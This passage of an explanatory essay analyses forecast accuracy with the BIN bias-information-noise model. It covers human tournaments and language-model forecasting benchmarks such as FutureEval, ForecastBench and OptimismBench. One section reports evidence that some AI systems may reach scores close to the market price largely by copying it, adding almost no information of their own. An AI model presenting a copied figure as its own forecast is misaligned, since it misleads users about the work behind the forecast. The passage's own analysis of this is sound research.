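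Satopää and colleagues see two further advantages in their model. It can split other scores, such as the log score, into the same three components. It also gives estimates of uncertainty, which Murphy's formula alone does not.

### Errors that repeat and errors that change

The machine-learning split starts with many answers to a single question. If *y* is the outcome and *p* is the forecast in one run, then

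average of (*p* − *y*)² = (mean *p* − *y*)² + variance of *p*.

The first term, which machine-learning researchers call squared bias, is the error of the average answer to this question, whatever the cause. "Persistent error" is a clearer name, because the term does not measure whether forecasts err in the same direction across questions. In the five WorldAtlas runs, the persistent error was 0.325 and the average score was about 0.36, so variance made up about a tenth of the total.

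In the classical version of this split, researchers train a model several times and measure how much its answers change. Turtel and colleagues did something similar when they trained three models that differed only in their random seed and got Brier scores of 0.164, 0.167 and 0.168. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and usually draw at least 30 answers to each question. They assume that the right answer is certain, which suits a science exam but not a forecast. A perfect forecaster who always gives 0.7 to events with a 70% chance has no variance, so this split would treat her entire expected score of 0.21 as persistent error.

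Hägele and colleagues report variance as a share of total error and find that this share rises when models reason for longer. In several settings, it is also higher for larger models. But the share can rise simply because persistent error shrinks. If persistent error falls from 0.09 to 0.01 while variance stays at 0.01, variance grows from 10% to 50% of the total, although the answers are just as stable as before.

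Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show how large this effect can be with multiple-choice answers. A model that picks the right answer eight times out of nine gets a variance share of 1.000, while one that picks the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. They also re-measured three model families on difficult questions using four other measures, such as how often two answers disagree, and found that the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest on all four. For forecasts, too, it is safer to report the amount of variance than its share.

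### Noise that repeats

The variance between runs of a fixed model is sampling noise. Noise in the BIN model is broader, because it includes all variation in forecasts between questions that is uncorrelated with the outcome. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has no sampling noise, but irrelevant details may still shift its forecasts in the same way every time. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which uninformative numbers in a prompt systematically shifted language models' judgments. The effect of such numbers is noise in the BIN sense if they vary from question to question, but bias if every prompt contains the same high number and it always raises the forecast.

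With several rollouts per question, the BIN model can in principle separate the two kinds of noise. The rollouts take the place of a group of forecasters, and the model estimates ρ, the covariance between two rollouts' readings of the same question. Since ρ measures the variation that repeats, and the total variance of a reading is γ + δ,

sampling noise = γ + δ − ρ,  repeated noise = ρ − γ.

For example, if γ is 0.36, δ is 0.28 and ρ is 0.50, the sampling noise and the repeated noise are each 0.14. Averaging the probits of five rollouts reduces the sampling noise to 0.028 but leaves the repeated noise at 0.14. If different rollouts find different evidence, ρ can be smaller than γ, which makes the figure for repeated noise negative. The average of many rollouts is then too cautious, and moving it away from 0.5 would help. Satopää and colleagues do not use ρ in this way, and the simulation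 in the BINtools guide underestimated ρ, so this split would be only a rough guide. It also requires more than one answer per question, although one is enough to estimate δ.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured repeated errors in seven recent language models by checking whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that a claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, repeated some questions in three wordings, and measured the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the calculated one.

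Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap (0.26), and their gaps varied by similar amounts between wordings. But the part that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.11 for GLM (0 to 0.25), so asking again would probably help GLM more. In most models, the persistent gaps were largely specific to individual questions, which makes them more like repeated noise than bias. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger forecasting errors, but a gap is not itself a forecasting error, since a model's probabilities can fit together and still be wrong.

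Graham and colleagues compared sampling noise with the effect of irrelevant cues more directly. They asked 20 questions in three versions and sampled each version 20 times. One version was neutral, and the other two included a cue, such as the user hoping for "yes" or for "no". When a model's answers varied appreciably, they varied several times as much within a version as between versions. But most of the questions were factual and had settled answers, and a cue may influence a forecast more because the evidence is less conclusive.

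Overconfidence is another form of noise that averaging cannot remove. Take a forecaster with no bias or noise, whose information is 0.36, on questions with a base rate of one half. Suppose she exaggerates by multiplying every probit by 1.5, which turns 0.70 into 0.78 and 0.90 into 0.97. The BIN model will then estimate her noise at 0.17 and her information at 0.48, although she has learned nothing new and nothing irrelevant has influenced her. Dividing her probits by 1.5 would reverse both changes. Estimated information can therefore increase because forecasts are bolder. AUC is a useful check because it depends only on the ranking of the forecasts, so it would not change.

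### The model's assumptions

The BIN model treats the forecasters in a group as interchangeable. Rollouts of one language model meet this assumption better than people do, but they share the same training and blind spots, so they are not separate forecasters in the ordinary sense. More rollouts show more precisely how the language model answers, but they add no new outcomes. The covariance ρ allows for agreement between rollouts if the analyst enters them as several forecasts of one event rather than as several events.

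The treatment of rollouts can also change the result. For one of their trained models, Turtel and colleagues attributed to changes in noise an improvement of 1.1% of the untrained model's Brier score when they used one answer per question, but a worsening of 1.5% with the median of five answers and 0.4% with all five pooled. These effects are about the size of the gap between the fitted and actual scores, so even their sign is uncertain. They came closer to a group of separate forecasters when they averaged each model's rollouts and treated the models from three training runs as the group's members, though those models still had the same starting point and training questions.

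Another assumption is that questions are independent. This roughly held in the human tournament, where the questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Questions generated from news articles may be more closely related. The two example questions in the paper by Turtel and colleagues, dated a day apart, both concern Russian diplomacy. If 200 questions come in clusters of five, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, they give only about as precise an estimate of the base rate as 91 independent questions would.

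Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026). They collected about 93,000 predictions by four language models, but these covered only 111 prediction markets about Ukraine, so they treated each market, rather than each prediction, as one independent observation. Even the markets may not be independent, since many were about whether a particular town would fall in the same war. The BIN method tolerates mild to moderate dependence, but Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that highly dependent events, such as those in macroeconomic forecasting, need models adapted to the case. BINtools can simulate dependent outcomes, so researchers can check how much dependence would worsen their own estimates.

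The model also assumes that bias, information and noise are the same for every question. Questions can still differ in difficulty. Satopää and colleagues simulated two events with identical parameters, and all the forecasters leaned the right way on one, while their forecasts of the other were spread around 0.5. The assumption fails if a language model knows much more about some topics than others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that forecasting ability varies greatly across kinds of question, and that recent news sometimes improves forecasts and sometimes makes them worse. An estimate of γ from a mixture of questions about elections and share prices may therefore not be accurate for either topic.

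Systematic errors that differ between topics can end up in the noise term. Suppose a language model's readings are 0.5 too high on military questions and 0.5 too low on diplomatic ones, with equal numbers of each and the same base rate. The errors cancel on average, so μ is zero, but they add 0.25 to the variance of the readings and therefore to δ. An analyst might then try to average away an error that is entirely predictable. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that noise may include systematic effects missing from their model. If their model fitted a treatment group better than a control group, the treatment could appear to reduce noise when it did not. They reply that the method worked across several treatments, in simulations and in their pilot experiment. That evidence all comes from people or simulated forecasters, so it is less reassuring for language models.

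Fitting the model separately to each topic would reveal some of these tilts. Khandoga and colleagues found that English-language news moved forecasts towards Russian capture of territory, by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not worsen forecasts on diplomatic questions. A single μ for both kinds of question could understate the territorial effect. Subject areas may be too broad, though. In *OptimismBench* (2026), which measures optimistic and pessimistic tilts in 16 language models, the individual scenario explained 24.2% of the variation in tilt and the subject area only 3.7%.

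The meaning of μ also depends on which outcome counts as "yes". In the example of 100 questions, suppose an analyst rewords half of each group so that "yes" becomes "no", and the language model's probabilities change to match. Half of the forecasts are still 0.8 and half 0.2, but the base rate is now 0.5, equal to the average forecast. Squared bias falls from 0.01 to zero, and missing information rises from 0.18 to 0.19. Murphy's terms change too, with reliability falling from 0.02 to 0.01. The Brier score remains 0.22 because the forecasts are no better or worse.

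Making "yes" mean change in every question, as in the human tournament data, avoids this problem. But a language model that gives change too high a probability may either expect too much change or favour the answer "yes". Asking each question both ways can separate these explanations. Khandoga and colleagues inverted their questions as a check and found that the wording did not explain the tilt towards Russian capture.

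## What forecasting tournaments show about people and about models

The main results from the BIN model are about people. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored forecasting tournaments on world events. Thousands of participants on one competing team, the Good Judgment Project, gave probabilities for hundreds of questions. One question asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by December 31, 2011, but it did not become one by then.

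### Training, teams and superforecasters

The organisers tried three ways of making people more accurate. They gave a randomly chosen group of participants a tutorial on probability, which covered how to start from the frequency of similar past events, average estimates from different sources, and avoid overconfidence and other biases. They also randomly assigned some participants to online teams, whose members could debate one another's forecasts but still answered individually. After each year, they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together in elite teams the next year. Because superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, their results reflect talent and motivation as well as the effect of the elite teams.

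Satopää and colleagues analysed yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, using each person's latest forecast as of 30 days before the question resolved. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of the comparison group's Brier score that each component removed, calculated as Shapley shares.

| Comparison | Questions | Brier score | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
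| Training, for individuals | 191 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training, for teams | 87 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Teaming, for untrained people | 87 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Teaming, for trained people | 191 | 0.19 → 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 140 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 140 | 0.19 → 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

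Lower noise made the largest contribution in every comparison. Training lowered individuals' noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but their bias only from 0.46 to 0.45. A bias of 0.46 means that people forecast as if a third of the questions would end in a change from the status quo, when about 19% did. The probability that teaming reduced bias was at least 0.99. Superforecasters had almost no bias (−0.09), but the estimates were imprecise, and the probability that they had less bias than trained teams was only 0.73.

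Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. The Brier shares support this, but superforecasters also had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 compared with 0.32). This difference accounts for only 8.1% of the score partly because noise makes information less useful. By the model's formula, raising information from 0.32 to 0.60 improves the score by about 0.016 if bias and noise stay at the untrained level, and by about 0.025 if they are already at the superforecasters' level.

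Satopää and colleagues also attribute about half of the comparison groups' total error to noise, and infer that eliminating it would halve the groups' Brier scores. This estimate is less secure than the comparisons between groups. Their parameters imply a Brier score of about 0.245 for the untrained individuals in the last row, who actually scored 0.19, and about 0.130 for superforecasters, who actually scored 0.08. The model therefore reproduces the gap between the two groups (0.11) much better than either score. By the model's own formula, removing only the untrained individuals' noise would lower their score from 0.245 to about 0.148, a reduction of 40% rather than half.

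### Why training against bias reduced noise

The organisers designed the training to reduce biases such as the neglect of base rates, but almost all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Someone who knows that 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and 0.90 only 9 to 1, is less likely to use the two interchangeably. Using the frequency of past events should also reduce noise, because it gives different people a similar starting point.

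The model's definitions also explain some of the result. Overconfidence, which the tutorial warned against, counts as noise. Neglecting base rates also counts mostly as noise if it makes some forecasts too high and others too low. To correct a bias that runs across all the questions, people may have to choose a suitable class of past events and look up how often they happened, which takes skill and effort. Satopää and colleagues warn that their explanations may benefit from hindsight, since earlier publications from the project had emphasised how training reduced bias.

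Team members also had reason to be careful, because they could see one another's forecasts and could lose status for an extreme forecast in the wrong direction. The organisers had also warned teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, which may be why working in teams reduced bias when training did not.

### How the mix changes as the deadline approaches

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution. All the treatments made less difference near the end, when the answer was becoming clearer to everyone. In the comparison of trained and untrained teams, noise reduction contributed most, and it contributed more 30 to 60 days out than in the final month. Bias reduction also contributed more earlier, while the contribution of information hardly changed.

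When trained people worked in teams, noise reduction accounted for almost half of their advantage throughout. As the deadline approached, the source of the rest shifted from reducing bias to having better information, plausibly because more news came out in the last weeks and team members could share what they found. Superforecasters' advantage over trained teams followed a similar pattern, except that around ten days before resolution they became more biased than those teams because their average forecast fell below the base rate.

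One suggested explanation is that superforecasters were trying to win. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. Her Brier score improves by about 0.0025 if the event does not happen and worsens by about 0.088 if it does. On average she loses about 0.002 per question, but 19 times out of 20 she gains a little on her rivals, which may be worth the risk if only first place counts. A proper scoring rule therefore encourages honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Of the events that superforecasters on average put below 5% five days before resolution, 1% happened, which does not by itself indicate overconfidence.

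### Combining people's forecasts

Satopää and colleagues later applied the model to methods of combining forecasts, treating each combined forecast as if it came from a single forecaster. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian aggregators, which use a statistical model of how forecasts relate to evidence, improve all three components.

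The result for simple averaging follows largely from the definitions. If the members of a group have the same expected bias and information, their average forecast has the same mean and the same covariance with the outcome as a typical member's forecast. Averaging can lower only the variance, and in the covariance identity a lower variance means less noise.

The coin game shows that averaging forecasts can fail to combine the forecasters' information. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that two tosses both land heads, and each sees a different toss. If both are heads, each forecaster answers 0.5, and so does the average, although together they have enough evidence to answer 1. If only one is heads, the average is 0.25, although together they could rule out two heads. Over many rounds, the average scores 0.094, compared with 0.125 for each forecaster alone and 0 for someone who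 saw both tosses. Neither forecaster was noisy, but the identity attributes the improvement from 0.125 to 0.094 to noise, which becomes negative because the average is too cautious.

A better aggregation method has to separate disagreement caused by different evidence from disagreement caused by different mistakes. Different evidence can explain only a limited amount of disagreement, so one Bayesian method in the study treats very large disagreements as partly noise. It needs just one forecast per person and no record of past performance. Ideally, it would also use what the forecasters believed before they saw their separate evidence, but the participants had not routinely reported this, so the researchers used 0.5. In a prediction market, a trader who knows something that others have missed can profit by buying or selling until the price reflects it. The project's market data were suitable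 for analysis in only one of the four years, so the finding about markets is based on fewer questions.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has compared bots with people since 2024, in a series it now calls FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters with strong records ("Pros") answer a sample of the bots' questions. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. For binary questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is based on the log score. On a binary question, Metaculus divides the bot team's probability for the actual outcome by the Pro team's, takes the natural logarithm of the ratio and multiplies it by 100, so a negative score means that the bots did worse.

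In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a score of −20.03 for the bots over 93 questions (95% confidence interval −28.63 to −11.41). Scores in the three previous tournaments were between −8.9 and −17.7, with no clear trend. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported that the score had risen to −1.25 over 99 questions (interval −4.87 to 2.37), and in summer 2026, Wilson reported −0.26 (p = 0.935). The improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance, although the change from spring to summer 2026 was not statistically significant.

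The bots improved on every type of question:

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.47 (21 questions) |

On binary questions, a score of −14.8 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 86% as much probability as the Pros did. By spring 2026 the figure was about 98%. The samples of multiple-choice and numeric questions are too small to show where bots are now strongest. The spring analysis contains no figures for calibration or discrimination, so it does not show whether the bots' probabilities had become closer to the actual frequency of events or better at separating events that happen from those that do not.

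Bots gained more than Pros from working as a team. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, although the two teams were almost level. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. One explanation is that individual bots' forecasts are noisier than individual Pros' forecasts, so taking the median removes more noise. Another is that the Pros never really worked alone. In the 2025 tournament, they could read one another's forecasts and comments, and they had two days for each question, compared with two hours for the bots. In summer 2026, four Pros still beat every individual bot.

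Larger teams of bots did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In the spring, performance began to fall once teams had more than ten members and levelled off at around 50. A median reflects the typical member of a group, and the ten best bots made up less than 4% of the summer field. Adding bots beyond the first few removes little more noise, while weaker bots add poorer information and more errors. Many of the bots may share the same errors, since Metaculus ran more than a third of the spring bots, mostly with the same prompt. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another, including specialists that would not rank highly overall.

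In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete directly with the public. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Specialised bots have done better. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build them, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20.

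### ForecastBench and the market price

Language models have shown a similar improvement on ForecastBench. In the benchmark's original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, members of the public 0.121 and the best language model 0.122. The gap between superforecasters and the best model was wider when questions about combinations of events were included, with scores of 0.076 and 0.130. By October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

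In July 2026, the institute announced that models had likely matched the superforecasters. The best system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events. AI systems had already caught up in May on dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices.

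Parity here depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newest systems answered different ones. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing systems that keep improving with human forecasts from two years earlier. It also argues that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

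Good Judgment's other objection is that systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the superforecasters had it too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant who submitted this price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than that. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 0.5. Superforecasters and Cassi's system scored about five points higher than copying the price would. On the 57 market questions from the human round that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the due date.

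A model can score close to the market by copying its price, so a close score is weak evidence that the model found out much for itself. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting company Vaticinus, measures what a model adds by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then checking how much the log score improves when the model's forecast is included. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the average improvement was about 0.001, and it did not grow as models advanced. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single round in 2024. Systems with research tools did modestly better than the benchmark's standard models, and Alur and colleagues' system also improved a market forecast when they combined the two. The BIN model would not reveal copying either, because it counts evidence taken from a price as information, just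 as it does evidence that a forecaster found independently.

### What equal scores leave unknown

Two forecasters can have nearly the same Brier score and need different remedies. Suppose half of the events happen and neither forecaster is biased. The BIN formula gives a score of 0.167 for a forecaster with information of 0.5 and no noise, and 0.166 for one with information of 0.7 and noise of 0.21. If all of that noise varies between runs, averaging many runs would improve the second forecaster's score to about 0.127, but it wouldn't help the first, who needs more evidence.

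The spring FutureEval results are weak evidence that people and bots reach similar totals in different ways. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could happen if the Pros gave more extreme probabilities. For example, if the Pros say 3% and the bots say 6%, the Pros gain 3 points on the bots when the event does not happen and lose 69 when it does. The two would tie on average if such events happened about 4.3% of the time. But the bots may instead have occasionally found decisive evidence that the Pros missed, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

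*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the biases of language models and Metaculus forecasters by topic. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, which the paper attributes to models learning human biases from their training data. But the correlation is based on only five topics, so a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.99. The correlation doesn't measure noise or missing information.

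No published study appears to have fitted the BIN model to people and language models on the same questions. Turtel and colleagues fitted it only to language models. Their estimates are not directly comparable with those from the Good Judgment Project, because the questions differ and "yes" does not always mean a change from the status quo.

The 2024 round of ForecastBench could support a first attempt, since superforecasters, members of the public and language models all answered its questions. But it has only 57 resolved market questions, while the smallest Good Judgment comparison has 87. It has many more dataset questions, but up to eight forecasts can come from the same data series, so they are far from independent. The models are also two years old. The new superforecaster round would allow a comparison with current models if it includes enough unrelated questions and the institute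 releases the individual forecasts.

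## Bias in one direction

Directional bias is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tended to expect too much change, and training in probability hardly reduced this bias. The direction of a language model's bias is harder to establish, because several other faults can produce the same gap between forecasts and outcomes.

### Faults that look like a tilt

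Suppose a set of questions is about hoped-for events, such as a bill passing or a drug working. Half of the events have a 20% chance of happening and half have a 40% chance, so 30% of them happen. Four forecasters answer each question, then answer its reversal ("Will the bill fail to pass?"). The average forecast on the reversed questions should be 70%.

| Forecaster | Answers for the two kinds of event | Average | Average when reversed | Sum |
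|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, who adds 10 points to every hoped-for event | 30%, 50% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Yes-sayer, who adds 10 points to whatever the question asks | 30%, 50% | 40% | 80% | 120% |
| Hedger, who moves every answer halfway to 50% | 35%, 45% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Overconfident forecaster, who doubles the difference between the two kinds | 10%, 50% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

On the original questions, the optimist, the yes-sayer and the hedger all overestimate the chance of "yes" by ten points on average, but only the optimist expects too much good news. We can identify the yes-sayer by reversing the questions, because the yes-sayer's answers to a question and its reverse add up to more than 100%. To tell the optimist from the hedger, we need questions where the hoped-for event is likely. If 70% of these events happen, the optimist's forecasts average 80% and the hedger's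 60%. The overconfident forecaster doesn't favor either answer on average, because her errors cancel out.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The most direct way to measure bias is to compare the average forecast with the base rate. By this measure, three older language models were biased towards "yes" on Metaculus questions. But the comparison can be misleading if the outcomes influenced which questions were included.

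In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. For some of the questions, six language models had to predict the month in which an advance would appear. For advances that came after a model's training data ended, all six typically gave dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

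Some of this lateness may come from the choice of events, since the date questions cover only advances that happened before the set closed. If each advance is equally likely to appear at any time in the next three years, a sound median forecast is 18 months away. But if the set includes only advances that appeared within a year, the typical one took six months, and the forecast looks a year late.

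Questions about the future partly avoid this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when a system would reach 83%. All of them gave a date later than May 2026, when it happened. But only questions that resolve early can be checked this soon, so this one was also likely to make forecasts look late.

### Reversing the question

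Wu and colleagues also asked whether each advance would happen by a given month. They then changed a detail, such as a threshold or a condition, to make the right answer "no". In one case, they raised the threshold and asked whether an AI system would score at least 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. The right answer was "yes" for 43% of the 6,411 questions.

| Model | "Yes" to true claims | "Yes" to altered claims |
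|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 93.2% | 90.8% |

The models hardly distinguished true claims from altered ones. They differed mainly in how often they answered "yes" to either.

Yes-or-no answers can make a bias in probabilities look much larger than it is. A forecaster who correctly gives every claim a 30% chance will answer "no" every time. Even someone who knew only that 43% of the claims were true would do best by always answering "no". They would be right 57% of the time, more often than any of the six models.

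We can roughly convert the models' answers into probabilities using their stated confidence, if we assume that each model was equally confident in its "yes" and "no" answers. GPT-4o answered "yes" to about 22% of the questions, with an average confidence of 73%. This implies an average probability of about 37%, only six points below the base rate. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 92%, with an average confidence of 76%, which implies an average probability of about 72%, or 29 points above the base rate.

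All six models were also overconfident on these questions, whichever way they leaned. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o had nearly the same expected calibration error (0.204 and 0.213), although GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o towards "no".

A claim and its altered version can both be false, so a model that answers "no" to both does not contradict itself. The label "no" is also less reliable than the label "yes", because it is based only on the original paper's abstract not supporting the altered claim, and another paper might support it.

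There is a clearer contradiction between Llama 3.3's yes-or-no answers and the dates it predicted. In the examples that Wu and colleagues give, the deadline in the yes-or-no question is the month in which the advance became public. Llama 3.3 said that 93% of the true claims would come true by their deadlines, but when it had to name a month, more than half of its dates were too late. The same model can therefore look too hopeful or too cautious about the same events, depending on how the question is asked.

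### Asking for both success and failure

*OptimismBench* tests for bias without any outcomes. Its 60 invented scenarios cover six areas of life, including study, business, health and public policy. In one, a student who has attended most classes is preparing for a final exam. A model gives the probability that the student passes in one prompt and the probability that the student does not pass in another. The two should add up to 100%. The benchmark's score, Skew, is

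Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

averaged over the scenarios, with 5 to 10 runs of each. The paper calls a positive score optimistic and a negative score pessimistic.

| Developer | Skew of each model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
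| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

By this measure, 14 of the 16 models are optimistic, and all the scores differ significantly from zero. When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and their answers added up correctly. The errors arose only when the models had to estimate the probability themselves.

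The scores were stable. Shorter and longer system prompts did not change their direction, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, moved them by less than a point. Whether the scenario described the person as "you" or as a friend made a difference of less than two points, which the paper presents as evidence against sycophancy. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages.

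*OptimismBench* looks for the source of the errors by comparing 11 base models, which have learned only to continue text, with chat versions of the same models after further training. This post-training lowered Skew by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. It also raised Skew by 54 points in Gemma-2-2b and lowered it by 3 points in Mistral-Small-24B, but the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time.

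The paper concludes that post-training sets the sign of the bias, but its results support a narrower claim, that post-training moves the score in a direction that depends on the model family. The sign changed in only six of the 11 pairs, and in two of those six the score started or ended within half a point of zero. The sign stayed the same in the other five, including Qwen2.5-7B, which went from +14.6 to +9.0. The Llama result is also less certain than it looks, because all four shifts were upwards, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

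### Which of the two answers is wrong?

If a model's probabilities for success and failure don't add up to 100%, at least one must be wrong, but you can't tell which from the sum. In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. If the true chance of passing is 80%, the first estimate was too pessimistic, but if it is 72%, the second was too optimistic, because the true chance of not passing is 28%.

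Swapping the labels for success and failure would also leave every Skew score unchanged, so Skew cannot measure optimism. The optimist in the opening table, whose answers add up to 100%, would have a Skew of zero, and the yes-sayer would have a Skew of +20. In the paper's introductory example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call that forecast hopeful, but its Skew is −15, which would count as pessimistic under the paper's definition.

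*OptimismBench* gives separate averages for success and failure for six models, which are more informative. Averaging the direct answer about success with 100 minus the answer about failure gives a combined estimate of success. Any amount that a model adds to both answers cancels out.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57 | 56 | +13 | 51 |
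| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 56 | +10 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 56 | +6 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54 | 51 | +5 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48 | 56 | +4 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 49 | −8 | 47 |

Skew varies by 21 points across these models, but the combined estimates vary by only five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same combined estimate, although the paper calls one optimistic and the other pessimistic. Haiku and Gemini Pro 3.1 fit the paper's own definition of pessimism, with the probability of success below 50 and the probability of failure above 50. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities and is not optimistic in the ordinary sense.

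The benchmark therefore mostly measures something closer to yes-saying than to optimism. If GPT-5.4-mini adds about the same amount to both answers, a forecast from a single question will be six or seven points too high, whichever outcome the question names. Asking the question both ways and combining the answers would remove this error, but not real optimism. Detecting real optimism would require actual outcomes, which invented scenarios don't have.

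In a smaller test from the same paper, seven models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks in a scenario were, and the two ratings added up to 16 to 42 points more than 100. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, the sums for six of the seven were 13 to 70 points below 100. The paper describes this as a bias that changes direction with the task, but neither pair of ratings has to add up to 100. A scenario can contain both a large opportunity and a large risk, and a cautious adviser may recommend neither course strongly.

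### Growth that stops

When a forecast concerns a quantity, such as next month's number of infections, bias can affect the extremes of the forecast more than its middle. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 language models for five percentiles of a future value, from the 10th to the 90th. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. The CRPS adds up, over every possible threshold, the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will not exceed that threshold. Lower scores are better.

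The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 days of accelerating growth, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every epidemic, an intervention later reduced transmission and cases fell. More capable models, as ranked by an index of benchmark results, made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control test, the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, and the correlation was +0.61. In these tests, the usual advantage of capable models therefore reversed only when the growth before the fall was accelerating.

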